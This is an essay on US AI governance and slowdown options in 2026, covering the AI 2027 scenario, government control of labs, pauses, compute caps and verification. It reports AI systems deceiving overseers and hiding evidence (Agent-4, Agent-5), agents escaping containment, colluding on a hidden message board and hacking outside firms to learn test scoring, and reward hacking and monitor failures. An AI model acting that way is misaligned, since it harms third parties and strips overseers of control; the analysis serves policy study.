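Congress issues subpoenas. The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Public anger led to this oversight, but the White House and OpenBrain designed it. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario splits into two endings.

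### Two endings and one committee

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which helps to build Agent-5, a successor that secretly serves Agent-4. Agent-5 works out what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure that none appears. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. Senior officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice, and the armed forces adopt it. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal in which a joint successor replaces them both. The joint successor exterminates humanity with biological weapons and drones in 2030.

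In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to reassess. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying and get it shut down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so OpenBrain's lead shrinks. To protect that lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. The five companies' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the merged project.

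The enlarged committee has ten to twenty members, about half executives and half government officials, including the president. The committee adopts some good rules. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave, and every member can read the others' conversations with the AI, which makes it hard to use the AI to plot against colleagues. Before the 2028 election, the members agree to give both major parties equal access to the AI's campaign advice, partly because they expect a whistleblower if they don't.

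In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, voters at town halls ask the vice president who controls the AIs, and he alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to take over. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins. The election is mostly fair because the committee that controls the AIs chooses not to interfere. The scenario's summary labels this part "OpenBrain Committee Takeover".

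*AI 2027* also argues that the arrangement can't last, because people would eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back. The members would then have to give it up or use the AI against democracy. The team considers both outcomes plausible and recommends neither ending. By July 2026 its organisation, the AI Futures Project, was proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

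Both endings follow the same leak and protests. Public pressure makes the committee reconsider, but ten people decide the outcome by vote, and one changed vote would have produced a tie. Other parts of the plot are a less convincing guide to the real United States. In the scenario, one company is clearly ahead and on good terms with the president, whereas in 2026 several companies were nearly level and one was fighting the Pentagon in court.

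### One project or several

The slowdown ending contains the best argument for a centralised project, which is that it can take the time to be careful. OpenBrain has twice as much compute as its Chinese rival before the merger and five times as much afterwards, so it can make up the time it spent on a slower, safer model. If several American companies had been a month apart, each would have feared losing to the others.

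But a lead makes caution possible without guaranteeing it. By February 2028 the president can seek a deal with China or attempt outright victory, and he chooses victory. Some of the researchers beg for more time to check a superintelligent successor but don't get it. Ending a domestic race may also speed up the international one, because the merger frightens China, which considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown.

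Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines security as well as racing, and finds the effect on security unclear. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work.) Suppose each of three companies has a 20% chance of losing its best model to thieves in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

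1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

A single project with the same defences would face a 20% chance of theft. However, Forethought points out that one large project might provoke bigger and earlier attacks. If those attacks raised its risk above 49%, merging would make theft more likely. A government could also protect several companies as well as it would protect one, which weakens the security case for merging them.

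How much a merger would concentrate power depends partly on how concentrated AI development would be without it. Going from fifty developers to one would be a huge change, but even going from three to one would take away more than one might expect from losing two companies. With three companies, a government can compare their accounts of what AI can do, and a researcher who resigns in protest can find another job in the field. With a single project, anyone planning a power grab from inside would also have only one organization to capture.

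Supporters can fairly reply that accountability is already weak, since private companies do most AI development with minimal oversight (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). That paper, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumes that the US government has taken direct control and looks for features that would make such a project safer. Some of the protections against a coup, such as sharing capabilities widely, would also help here. *AI 2027* adds that developers could train AI systems to follow the law instead of particular people, and allow the most powerful capabilities to be used only while many people watch.

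A government could also confine the project to training base models and testing them for catastrophic risks. Several companies would then adapt the models and sell them to the public. This would keep the project from controlling every use of AI, although its staff would still see each new model before anyone else.

Whoever runs the project could drop most of these safeguards in an emergency. The committee in *AI 2027* writes its own rules and could presumably rewrite them. Safeguards are stronger if an outside body has to consent to any change, such as a legislative committee with access to the project's records or a court that can order the project to stop. Secrecy makes this kind of oversight difficult, because outsiders can't enforce a rule if they don't know when someone has broken it.

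### What the US government did in 2026

By December 2026, the United States had not announced a centralised project, but it had used contracts, export controls, informal requests and secrecy to influence frontier developers.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Means |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | The defence secretary tells the Pentagon to require that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" | Procurement |
| February and March | The Pentagon takes coercive action against Anthropic | Procurement |
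| 2 June | President Trump orders a voluntary framework for early access to frontier models | Executive order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | Export controls |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 | Government request |
| 1 July | Anthropic's two models return | Restriction ends |
| 8 July | Axios reports that OpenAI has approval for a broad launch | Informal approval |
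| 30 October | The White House's cyber office refuses to release any records on the framework | Secrecy |

The January instruction, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, conflicted with Anthropic's policy. The company wanted its military contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's position rests on the serious democratic argument that an elected government should decide how its armed forces use a lawful tool, rather than Anthropic executives who are not accountable to voters.

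But the Pentagon could have acted on that argument by choosing another supplier. It went further by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which puts pressure on other defence contractors to drop the company. OpenAI signed its own contract for work on classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A promise to obey the law is also a weaker limit where Congress has written few rules. A Senate committee responded by approving limits on military AI and autonomous weapons, while the House version of the bill gave the Pentagon more discretion.

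The June order, by contrast, responded to AI's growing skill at hacking, which Anthropic's Mythos model had shown in April. The government wanted to examine models like Mythos before release, and the order lets companies volunteer to give it access for up to 30 days. A clearinghouse helps government and industry share information about software flaws and repair them. Brennan Center (2026) described the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with real risks to national security.

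One clause of the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A legal analysis in Just Security argued that the president couldn't have imposed one without a statute anyway. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that the order assigned a group led by the National Security Agency to write the framework. Yet the government already had a civilian route. According to the James Madison Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had been offering their models to CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, since 2024. An intelligence agency knows more about hacking than a civilian one, but works in much greater secrecy.

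Ten days after the order, and three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using that model and Mythos. Anthropic withdrew both models from Americans too, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Both came back on 1 July (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The government was concerned about security, and Anthropic could hardly call that concern baseless after keeping an earlier Mythos model from the public for the same reason. Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

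Lee (2026) observed in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that it was at first unclear whether the government was singling out Anthropic. OpenAI's experience two weeks later suggested that it wasn't. At the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company had no published standard to meet, because the voluntary framework did not yet exist.

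Critics on the right reached the same conclusion as those on the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order was really creating a mandatory approval system. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restrictions on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. Delays of 12 and 19 days are too short to do much damage to a lead of several months, but a delay of unknown length before every release might.

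### Seven unpublished pages

The finished framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read it by then, while most open-source developers had missed the preview. A small developer can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, so secret rules favour the companies that are already ahead.

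Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records in August and then sued. In September it narrowed its request to the text, the terms for companies that join the clearinghouse, the documents that identify the government's "trusted partners" and the legal authority for the system. The government reached an agreement with the group that month but then refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

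The government withheld all 30 records (60 pages) it found on its framework for reviewing AI before release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It withheld the framework itself under exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged internal discussions.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing full details of how the government tests for hacking could help attackers, and a developer could use them to train a model to pass. It is much harder to see how knowing which law allows the government to run the system would help an attacker. Foreign governments also have an interest, since the framework may stop companies from sharing models with them, which Conner lists as an unanswered question. In *AI 2027*, a narrow definition of deployment shuts out the British, and a clause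 in an unpublished document could do the same.

### Control of companies without control by the public

The events of 2026 show that the American government can control its frontier AI developers. One withdrew its best models within days of releasing them, and another waited for permission that no law required. This control was also democratic in a thin sense, since the president, unlike the companies' executives, had been elected.

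Voters can't hold a president responsible for decisions they can't examine. They had no public standard for judging whether Fable was too dangerous or GPT-5.6 was safe enough. The administration restricted Anthropic's models while fighting the company over its Pentagon contract, so outsiders couldn't rule out retaliation. The similar treatment of OpenAI, which had better relations with the Pentagon, makes retaliation less likely, but a published reason would have been far better evidence.

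In a hypothetical example of abuse from the Center for American Progress, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this happened. The fictional committee in *AI 2027* at least gives both parties equal access, while the real framework has no public rule on this.

So the executive branch was mainly in control, without public involvement. Companies had some influence because their cooperation was formally voluntary and the largest had seen the rules. The government's control was far more limited than the committee's in *AI 2027*, since rival companies still existed, journalists reported each restriction within days, and both restrictions ended within three weeks.

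*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order has the right structure but should be mandatory. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving presidents a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. The James Madison Institute objects that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. That is a good reason to keep the power narrow. But an informal choke point already exists with no clear limits, and a law could at least add a time limit and a right of appeal.

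Congress has several ways to regain oversight. Its new Democratic majorities can demand the seven pages when they take over in January 2027. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) describes a law that requires a Pentagon committee to assess where AI is heading and report to Congress by 31 January. Congress could also pass a licensing law that limits the president's powers, but it would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

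## How a slowdown could start, and what it would restrict

A licensing law would let Congress slow AI down as well as oversee it. Progress could also slow if the technology reaches a limit, one company stops, or several companies settle on a common pace. Pressure for a slowdown grew sharply in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI lost control of its agents during a test.

### When the technology stalls

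In the Plateau scenario, Özcan and colleagues imagine AI progress slowing because of technical limits, without anyone deciding to slow it. Models released in 2025 are good at code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but they still predict that bowling balls float. General-purpose agents lose track of long tasks. Developers have used most of the good text on the internet, and AI-generated text is an expensive and poor substitute.

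AI companies rely more on training by trial and error, with software called verifiers to mark the answers. Each field needs its own verifier, and models often learn to fool it instead of doing the task, a failure called reward hacking. Meanwhile, a trade war and a weak American economy frighten investors. Training runs still reach well over 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, because companies had started building the data centres before the downturn. Funding then runs short, and progress has flattened by the end of the year. Talk of an arms race also fades, because defence analysts no longer expect AI to give either side a decisive edge.

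In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, tries one last training run with five times the compute of any public model. In the ending called A Bright Winter, the run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash and many start-ups close, but cheap models that work on phones and laptops keep spreading, and most people have time to adapt.

In the other ending, Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds. Four months later, a company called OmniAI releases an open-weight model that is about as good, with protections meant to stop anyone retraining it to do harm. A research collective breaks the protections by December. Criminals then use the model to launch waves of ransomware attacks on shops, logistics networks and town governments. The United States, the EU and China ban open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but they can't recall the copies already in circulation.

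Most of Plateau's assumptions had failed by the end of 2026. Agents could finish software tasks that take a person 12 hours, and investors were paying for more data centres than ever. In Plateau, enormous training runs bring little progress, but in 2026 Anthropic advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of the compute Plateau assumes for the largest models. The prediction about reward hacking was right, but the models doing it were capable enough to cause real damage.

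AI developers could still run out of money, because Anthropic and several others spend far more than they earn. A slowdown caused by a lack of funding would give governments time, but one better training method could end it within months, as FrontierAI's last training run does in Decentralised Mayhem.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They hacked at least two outside companies: Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, and Modal Labs, a computing company, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had been measuring how well the agents could hack. It had reduced their safeguards so the test would show their full ability, as it explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, but nobody had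 told them to attack Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

The incident changed the argument about where the danger lies, because most earlier rules and promises concerned the release of finished models, and these agents did their damage while still inside the company. Altman, who had long favoured fast development, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace itself to give society time to prepare.

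### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused some of its training. It cited the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

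OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. The company estimates that this adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. Fortune (2026) reported that staff have to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

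The procedure failed about a month later. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

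OpenAI announced a wider pause on 25 September. That day it had also disclosed that its agents went beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models meant for release | All training, evaluation and use with tools of the most capable models |
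| How long | Two weeks, with the largest planned run held back for longer | From 20 September, when the affected run stopped, to 1 October |
| Condition for restarting | Better-secured research systems and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence that models behave as intended | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attempts by testers to break out |

The September pause covered much more work, even though the incident behind it did less harm. OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch it if it did. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the incident had "exposed a gap" in its controls. OpenAI planned a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had cut frontier training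 off from the live internet and built a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

The pauses did some good for safety, because OpenAI used the time to fix particular faults. They did much less to slow AI down, because together they lasted less than four weeks and other companies kept working. OpenAI also set the conditions for restarting and judged for itself when it had met them. No outside body had clear authority to stop it from restarting too early.

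Anthropic didn't join the August pause. Days before OpenAI's announcement, it had published a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a post Anthropic published in June as calling for a global pause. The two positions are consistent if a company thinks that everyone should slow down and that stopping alone would achieve little.

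### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might make AI improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the American government to support international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

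The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, the blogger thezvi roughly estimates in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals presumably include many people who don't work on AI research, and well-known researchers signed at a much higher rate. SpaceX's AI company was notably absent.

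Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the statement as a request for Washington's help. A simple game shows why executives might need that help even though they can slow their own companies. Suppose companies A and B can each slow down or race. The table gives the value of each result to A and then to B.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
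| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies would rather slow down together (3 each) than race together (2 each). But A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). The same is true of B, so both race. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise whatever the other does.

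If an enforcer imposes a fine of 2 on any company that races, racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, and racing together is worth 0 instead of 2. Each company then does better by slowing down, whatever the other does. Without the fine, a company always gains 1 by racing, so the expected penalty has to be more than 1. If the enforcer catches only half of those who race, the fine has to be more than 2.

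The signatories didn't explicitly ask for an enforcer, but their tools would do little in a game like this without one. None of the companies could easily fill that role. A rival acting as inspector would see trade secrets and might set the limit just above its own best model. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also break antitrust law, a problem that Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, raised. A government can impose the same rule on every company under its control but not on companies abroad, which is why the signatories asked for an international effort.

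Fines may be unnecessary if the companies are frightened enough. If the danger reduced the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, each company would slow down as long as it expected the other to do so, and reliable checks might then be enough. But in August one company stopped for two weeks and its closest rival explained why it would not, which gives some reason to doubt that the companies were that frightened.

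Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement too soft. He objected to the claim that extra time could go into security measures and oversight, since neither would contain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. Thezvi agreed with him about the risks but thought a blunter text would have lost many signatures. But because the text was vague, people who wanted a few months for better computer security signed the same words as people who feared human extinction, and the two groups may want very different things when someone proposes an actual limit.

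The idea soon had support outside the companies. On 3 September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged developers to coordinate their pace (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). In October OpenAI proposed combining joint action by companies with government measures to change their incentives and help with monitoring. It has also promised to work on voluntary industry standards with or without government support. The game suggests that such standards would help most with precautions that cost little, and least with a limit that a company could profit from breaking.

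### A ban by statute

A law could limit companies whether or not they agreed. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed the bill.

A ban on superintelligence has to take effect before one exists, so the bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that this would make existing systems illegal. Supporters could answer that a ban with no safety margin would come too late, but a broad list of traits also gives officials wide discretion over ordinary software. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority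 for the next Congress.

Calls for a ban predate the bill. In 2025 more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed a Future of Life Institute call to prohibit superintelligence. Under the text, which the AI Safety Newsletter printed, the ban would stay until there was scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in". That would give the public a say over when development resumed, but the signatories didn't explain how to measure public support. A statute could at least assign the decision to a legislature, which voters can replace.

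President Trump was unlikely to sign a ban. Just before OpenAI's September pause, he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### What each limit would stop

Companies and legislators who want to slow AI down can limit four different things.

| Limit on | What it would stop | What could continue |
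|---|---|---|
| Training size | Runs above a set amount of compute | Smaller runs, better methods, use of existing models |
| Automated AI research | AI systems improving AI with little human help | Research led by people, new products, more data centres |
| Data centre construction | Growth in the supply of compute | Training and research on existing chips |
| Release | Use of a new model by the public | Training, testing and use inside the company |

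Release is the easiest thing to limit, because everyone can see when a model is on sale. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of the model's hacking ability. It continued some of its work on Astra under stricter security, which it had to do to learn more about the model. But a limit on release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and it lets a company keep using the model for its own research.

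Limits on data centres are nearly as visible, but they take effect slowly. In Plateau, the largest training runs go ahead even after investors lose enthusiasm, because the data centres were already being built. Similarly, a ban on new sites today would leave companies with the data centres they already have. It would also affect hospitals and offices that want to run existing models, because companies use the same chips to run models and to train new ones.

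Of the four, automated research is closest to what most signatories of Pacing the Frontier fear, and it is also the hardest to define. A researcher who asks a model to find a mistake in training code is using AI to improve AI, and so is a company that lets 10,000 agents design its next model. A rule would have to distinguish between the two, perhaps by the amount of compute or by how much of the work people review. Larsen and Dean's proposal to move chips out of capability research avoids part of the problem, because an auditor could count chips without judging each experiment. But a company might describe its capability research as something else.

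### How a compute cap erodes

Training size looks like the simplest thing to limit, because a legislator can write it as a number. The difficulty is that developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. If that rate continues for t years, a fixed cap of C allows a model that would originally have taken

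C × 6^t

After two years the factor is 36. The table shows how far a cap of 10^27 FLOP would therefore have to fall to keep the most capable legal model at the same level.

| Years since the cap began | Original compute equivalent of the largest legal run (FLOP) | Cap needed to hold capability steady (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
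| 3 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

A falling cap on computing power soon becomes hard to enforce. After two years, it would be less than half of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-5. After three, it would be below what Moonshot, which had far fewer chips than the American leaders, used for Kimi K2.5. Inspectors could start by watching a few enormous data centres, but as the cap fell they would have to watch many ordinary ones.

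A cap of 10^27 FLOP would also have been too high from the start, because according to Kaplan, most of the 2026 Claude models took less than a tenth of that to train. The ban in Decentralised Mayhem, which applies from 10^26 FLOP, would not have covered them either, even if Anthropic had published their weights.

The sixfold figure describes past progress and may not hold. The Centre for Future Generations uses a rate of about threefold a year, which gives ninefold after two years. A cap might slow the search for better methods, because researchers test many of them with large experiments. But automated research could speed up the search, and a cap on the size of each training run leaves companies free to spend the rest of their compute on automated research.

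So a compute cap can delay advances in AI by a year or two, but it can't hold AI at one level for long. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to lower the cap regularly, limit research into better methods, or do both.

### Plan A and Plan S

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a much longer delay. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and postpone superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is subtitled "Plan A", and the team recommends it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) praises the forecasting record of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team. That record is some reason to take the 2030 date seriously, but it is little evidence of whether the plan would work, since Kokotajlo does not predict that governments will adopt it (Rodriguez and Cox,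 2026).

Under Plan A, the two countries continue development at a slower pace, with inspections to check that both comply, and they share research. Sharing removes much of the reason to race, as it did among the companies in Gan's model, because neither side can build a lead from a discovery that both receive. But discoveries that make training cheaper would also help anyone outside the deal who obtained them.

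In Plan A, eleven years pass between the deal and superintelligence. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a compute cap fixed in 2029 would by 2040 allow the equivalent of about 360 million times as much compute. Even with a threefold yearly gain, the factor would be about 177,000. A cap alone could not produce that delay, and Plan A also restricts dangerous progress in algorithms. This restriction makes the plan far more intrusive than a limit on large data centres, because a better algorithm can begin as a few pages of mathematics.

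The alternative called Plan S is a full halt to frontier development. One version would also dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. Supporters of Plan S believe that developers are not on course to make superintelligence do what people intend. If so, a slower approach to superintelligence may end in the same disaster a few years later. Soares similarly thinks that society should deal with the worst risks by never building the systems that would cause them.

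The strongest argument for Plan A over a halt is that safety researchers need capable models to study and work with, and a halt would give them more time without better models. One commentator whom thezvi quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much agents had sped up the best safety researchers. He now thinks an extra six months might decide the outcome.

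A halt may also be more fragile than it looks. A secret project with 100,000 chips would be a minor danger under Plan A, because the permitted projects would have far more compute and better models, but under Plan S it might have the best AI in the world. If those chips were H100s, they would have been well under 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so inspectors could miss only a tiny share of chips without allowing such a project. Dismantling the chip industry would make the project harder to supply, but it would also crash the stock market and require large payments to the companies affected.

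Plan A is easier to defend for someone who thinks safety research is making progress and needs more time, while Plan S makes more sense to someone who thinks no amount of work before 2040 will be enough. Both depend on governments acting before they can be certain the danger is real.

### What a slowdown would cost

The most obvious drawback of a slowdown is that people would wait longer for AI's benefits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on superintelligence, but it also cites AI's help with scientific discovery, new treatments and defence against cyberattacks. Existing models would remain available in Plan A, so people would miss only the additional benefits of more capable ones. Those could still include a treatment that someone with an incurable disease is waiting for.

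How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how far ahead people look. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% chance of catastrophe if developers build it now, and otherwise brings the same benefit every year. Over 50 years, building it now gives an expected 0.8 × 50, or 40, years of benefit. Waiting ten years also gives 40 if the delay removes the risk completely, and fewer if it doesn't. Over 200 years, building it now gives an expected 160 years of benefit. Waiting ten years leaves 190 years in which to benefit, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk to below about 16%.

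Besides the benefits of AI, a catastrophe would destroy other things, including the lives people already have. This leaves them out, so it makes delay look worse than it is. Still, it helps explain why people who agree about the risk can disagree about a slowdown. Companies have no special expertise in weighing the present generation against later ones, which is a good reason to settle the question through elections.

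A second objection is that a slowdown lets rivals gain on whoever slows down. This objection is strongest for a company acting alone, because the leading American developers are so close together that one of them can lose its place by pausing for a few weeks. A joint American slowdown would be less risky, given how far behind China is. Trump defended the refusal to slow down by saying that the United States was "leading China by a lot". If he is right, the lead is a better reason for a short slowdown than for a race, because a large lead makes a pause less risky.

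Progress could also jump when a slowdown ends. Suppose a government forbids large training runs for a year, while the world's stock of AI chips triples and algorithms become six times as efficient. The first company to resume could then use 18 times as much effective compute as before, and society would have to adapt all at once to progress that would otherwise have come gradually. If the ban had also stopped research on algorithms, the jump would be only threefold. A short ban on training alone may therefore be worse than a longer, milder limit that also covers research, unless governments use the time to prepare.

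Finally, a slowdown could protect the companies that are already ahead. TechSpot reported that calls by Altman and Amodei to slow development had helped to provoke an antitrust lawsuit. Suspicion is reasonable when the leaders of an industry ask for limits on it, but whether a limit protects them depends heavily on its type. A cap on training restricts the largest developers first and lets smaller ones catch up to the cap, which at the pace of 2026 might take them around half a year. A licence that requires elaborate monitoring and a 186-page risk report favours the leaders, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for both and a newcomer may not be able to. Legislators should therefore be most suspicious of a leader that wants strict conditions for entry and no cap on its own models.

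## How rivals could check that a slowdown is real

A government that agrees to slow down in return for a rival's promise will want to verify that the rival is keeping that promise. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists things a state might want to confirm, such as the properties of a training run, whether the developer ran the agreed safety tests, and how much compute it has.

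Most proposals start with chips, because inspectors can count chips and can't count copies of a program. The checks then form a chain.

| Step | Evidence, and who gathers it | What it reveals | Secrets at risk | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Factory and sales records, checked by auditors from both sides | How many chips exist and who bought them | Customer lists, factory output | Records exist, but smuggling has left gaps |
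| Locate them | Declarations, site visits and signals from the chips, checked by inspectors | Where the chips are | Positions of sensitive sites | Visits are possible now; signals need secure chips |
| Establish their use | Network taps, sensors and chip security features, checked by the rival's technicians | Whether chips are training a model or serving users | Model weights, training methods, users' conversations | Prototypes, with most of the engineering behind schedule |
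| Find undeclared chips | Satellite images, power use, intelligence and whistleblowers, mostly gathered by each state for itself | Hidden sites and projects | Spies' sources, informants' names | Familiar methods, unproven for this purpose |
| Settle disputes | All of the above, judged by regulators and then by political leaders | Whether an oddity is a breach | Evidence that a state would rather not show | No agreed procedure |

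*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Brundage, Heim and colleagues, 2025) found that states could eventually rely on six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Because the approaches overlap, none has to be very reliable on its own. If each had only a 30% chance of catching a large violation, and they failed independently, the six together would have an 88% chance of catching it (1 − 0.7⁶). In practice, failures would be less independent. A state that expelled all foreign inspectors would disable several approaches at once, though the expulsion would itself be a warning.

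Baker and colleagues looked only at AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, and they think the underlying research still needs significant progress.

### Counting and locating the chips

Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. In Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, the American and Chinese governments order those companies to supply only licensed customers and let auditors from both countries check. New chips then go straight to data centres that both sides can inspect.

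Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the plan and its supplements, describes how inspectors start with the biggest owners and work down. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Sellers also declare their large sales, so analysts can investigate any shipment that only the buyer or the seller declared.

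Such records have already failed under American export controls. Court documents summarised in the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describe falsified shipping papers for at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's compute and about 4% of the world's working stock at the time.

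China had no duty to report those chips, though under an agreement it would. But a government that meant to cheat could most easily leave off its list the chips already missing from other countries' records.

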